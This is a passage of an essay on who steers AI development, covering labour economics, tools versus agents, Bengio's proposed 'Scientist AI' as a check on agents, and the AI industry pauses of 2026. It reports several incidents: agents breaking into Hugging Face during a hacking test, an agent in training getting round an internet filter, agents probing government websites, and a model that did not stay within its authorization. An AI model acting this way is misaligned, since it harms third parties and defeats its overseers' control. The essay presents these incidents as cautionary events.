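Developers have also changed the direction of AI. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with large pledges from donors who expected no financial return. He says Mechanize is also doing differential development, since it wants to speed up agents before others can build competitive tools.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued against that order in his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap". Alan Turing had proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have been too attached to imitating people. If a machine helps workers do something new, employers still need them, but if it replaces them, they lose their bargaining power to its owner. They may then be too weak to demand a different kind of technology, which is the trap in the title.

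Brynjolfsson adds that most of the value doesn't come from imitation. If an ancient Greek inventor had automated every job of his time, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots, tunics and leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. This is a good reason not to judge AI by how many existing jobs it can do. It is a weaker objection to Barnett and colleagues, who expect automated industries to invent new things too.

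Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that recent technology has leaned too far towards automation, and that this has held down demand for workers and productivity growth. Taxes may be part of the cause. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. If a worker and a machine each cost $100 before tax, a company pays more than $125 for the worker and about $105 for the machine. It may therefore buy the machine even if the machine does the job slightly worse.

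The evidence that AI itself is going the wrong way is not conclusive. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) calls his evidence of large distortions in industrial automation, health care and energy "suggestive". Acemoglu and Restrepo, quoted by MIT Sloan, admit that "we currently lack definitive evidence" that companies are putting their resources into the wrong kind of AI. They say only that markets give no compelling reason to expect a good balance. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans accepts that prices and regulations influence the direction of technology, but he calls Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that powerful people have much discretion beyond that controversial.

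Subsidies might also work less well for AI than for solar power. A better language model can improve both tools and agents, whereas a better solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant. A company that sells tools may also collect detailed records of how experts do their jobs, which a developer could use to train agents to replace those experts. A government that wanted more tools would therefore have to pay for things that agents can't easily use, such as research on how people catch a system's mistakes.

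### Will full substitutes win?

Drago hopes that the market will do much of this work. He expects people whose jobs are under threat to pay for tools that keep them competitive, just as people pay to undo the effects of fast food. There are far more workers than employers, so toolmakers would get more customers and faster feedback, and their products would improve with scale as solar panels did. He also sees that the opportunity may close, because people who have lost their wages can't buy tools. (He has an interest in the answer, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI systems that each serve one person.)

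Barnett and colleagues reply with their comparison between a person with a vacuum cleaner and a robot that cleans by itself. Suppose a cleaner earns $160 a day and does 20 rooms, at a cost of $8 a room. Better equipment might let her do 40 rooms, lowering the cost to $4. But if each room takes at least four minutes of her time, she can do at most 120 in an eight-hour day, so at the same wage the cost can't fall below $1.33 a room. Robots have no such minimum, because nobody has to be there while they clean.

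Barnett and colleagues are right that human time sets a limit on what tools can do. But the comparison doesn't show when robots will get below that limit, and a robot that costs $10 a room costs more than the cleaner. Some customers also want a person to be there, just as people pay for a concert when they could play a recording. Others may want somebody to hold responsible if a necklace goes missing.

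The evidence on people working with AI is not very encouraging for Drago. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were stronger than AI at the task, and worse when AI was stronger. Chess followed the same pattern. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

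Those experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier, and many tested single decisions, such as whether a review was fake, rather than whole jobs. Other studies have found large benefits from AI tools. In a study of about 5,000 customer support workers, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent, and by much more for beginners. But the study didn't compare the assisted workers with an AI agent working alone.

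That comparison would decide the matter. Researchers would have to give the same whole jobs to experts with good tools and to agents working without people, count the cost of finding and fixing mistakes, and repeat the test with each new generation of systems. If the experts' lead shrank steadily in nearly every job, that would support Barnett and colleagues. If it held up in many jobs, or if customers kept paying extra for human work, that would support Drago. His claim that tools were more useful than agents dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so old comparisons can't settle the question.

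In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed another alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a confidence level for each answer. A researcher could ask it which drugs might treat a disease. A company could also use it to estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

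Someone could turn a system of Bengio's design into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would make the most money and carrying out the answer. So the design doesn't stop people from building agents, and it would probably lose customers to them if it were sold only as a substitute. It is more promising as a check on agents, because it wouldn't have to outperform them as long as customers or governments insisted on using it.

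### The pauses of 2026

Changing a technology's direction can take decades, as it did with solar power, but in 2026 several AI companies slowed parts of their work within weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, on models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

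In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. News agencies gave different causes for the pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization.

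Anthropic made narrower changes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. It also decided to delay training one new model by at least six weeks.

Employees of AI companies issued a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."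 But outside evaluators slow development only if the company acts on their findings, and neither Altman nor Musk agreed to a slower schedule in those statements.

Others refused. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Zuckerberg's argument would be good if a company's mistakes harmed only the company itself, but OpenAI's agents broke into somebody else's computers. A company that decides for itself when to delay a model is therefore also deciding how much risk other people face.

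### A company's delay and an industry's

A company can delay its own model without delaying the technology much. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of the next. A two-month pause delays the new capability by two months, but a year-long pause delays it by only four, because the second company releases it first. In general, the delay is the length of the pause or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. It can be shorter still if the second company speeds up when it sees a chance to lead.

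A paused company may also make up lost time, since its engineers keep thinking and it may keep buying chips. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run, and in November it still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Evidence that the industry's course had changed would be the leading companies releasing new models later than their earlier pace implied, without a rival filling the gap or the companies speeding up afterwards. A few weeks after the pauses, it was too early to observe this.

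Still, the pauses refute the strongest claims about inevitability. Companies under great commercial pressure stopped profitable work because their own systems frightened them, and one shelved a model it had planned to sell. A short delay can be worthwhile even if rivals catch up, since the company may fix a flaw that would have hurt people. The refusals don't show that the pace is fixed either. Zuckerberg and Trump could have answered differently, which would have made a slowdown more likely.

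### Who is entitled to choose?

If the leading companies could agree on a slower pace, many people would welcome that but still wonder why a few executives should decide it. Developers have a financial stake in the decision. They also know more about their systems than anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them, but knowing how a bridge might fail doesn't give an engineer the right to decide whether a town should have one.

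A single company needs little authority to pause, because apart from its contracts it owes nobody a new model. It needs a better justification to continue, because continuing can put people at risk without their consent. Someone with a fatal illness might reply that delay puts her at risk too. That is a strong reason to count her interests, but she would have the same complaint against a drug company that studied another disease, and few people think such a company wrongs her.

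When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, and competition law often forbids such agreements. An agreement between companies to slow AI could protect the public or protect leading companies from newcomers, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which. This is a good reason to require government approval for any such agreement and for governments to publish its terms.

Governments also have a better claim than companies to make rules for everyone, at least where voters can remove them. But AI built in California can put a clerk in Manila out of work, and voters in the Philippines can't remove the American government. Officials may also want the technology for their own armies. An international agreement would represent more of the people affected, though it would give dictatorships the same standing as democracies.

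It seems that everyone affected by AI should have a say in it. They can't all vote on each new model, but they can take part in smaller decisions that affect them closely. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract lets a writer use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it or treat AI output as a writer's work in order to pay people less. The writers didn't stop the technology or decide its pace, but they helped decide whether it would assist or replace them, which is also the choice in the engineer's case. Her customers' clerks may know better than she does which parts of their work they would like to give up, and she could ask them before she designs anything.

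Such bargains depend on workers having power, as the writers did because they could stop production. Unorganized clerks often can't do that. Gans reports that Acemoglu and Johnson found that companies made different choices about technology where workers had more power. If this is right, the people with the strongest interest in the direction of AI may get a say only by organizing while employers still need them.

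### What one person can be blamed for

People who emphasize developers' choices can end up blaming a junior engineer for what only joint action can change, and this may benefit those with more power. In the mid-2000s, the oil company BP encouraged people to calculate their own carbon footprints. The calculation was somewhat useful, but it drew attention to drivers rather than to the company that sold the petrol or the government that set the taxes. Similarly, an AI company may benefit if its engineers worry about their own conduct instead of the law.

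The history of solar power supports this objection. Panels became cheap mainly because governments and manufacturers acted on a large scale, and a few conscientious people paying $100 a watt would have made little difference. Drago compares people who say "the incentives made me do it" with those who say they were following orders. The comparison is too harsh on someone who can change little and has a family to support, but it is fairer to an executive who says competition forces him to hurry while he lobbies against rules that would slow his competitors too.

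But joint action is made up of individual actions. Before Germany passed its law, campaigners in cities such as Aachen had persuaded local utilities to pay owners of solar panels enough to cover their costs, and members of parliament then pushed for a national version. None of them could have changed the industry alone, and blaming any one of them for the price of panels would have been absurd. But it was fair to ask whether they would help change the rules when they had the chance.

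The engineer is in a similar position. Her colleagues may ask her to sign a letter, or a legislator may ask what her company's agents can do, and she decides how to answer.
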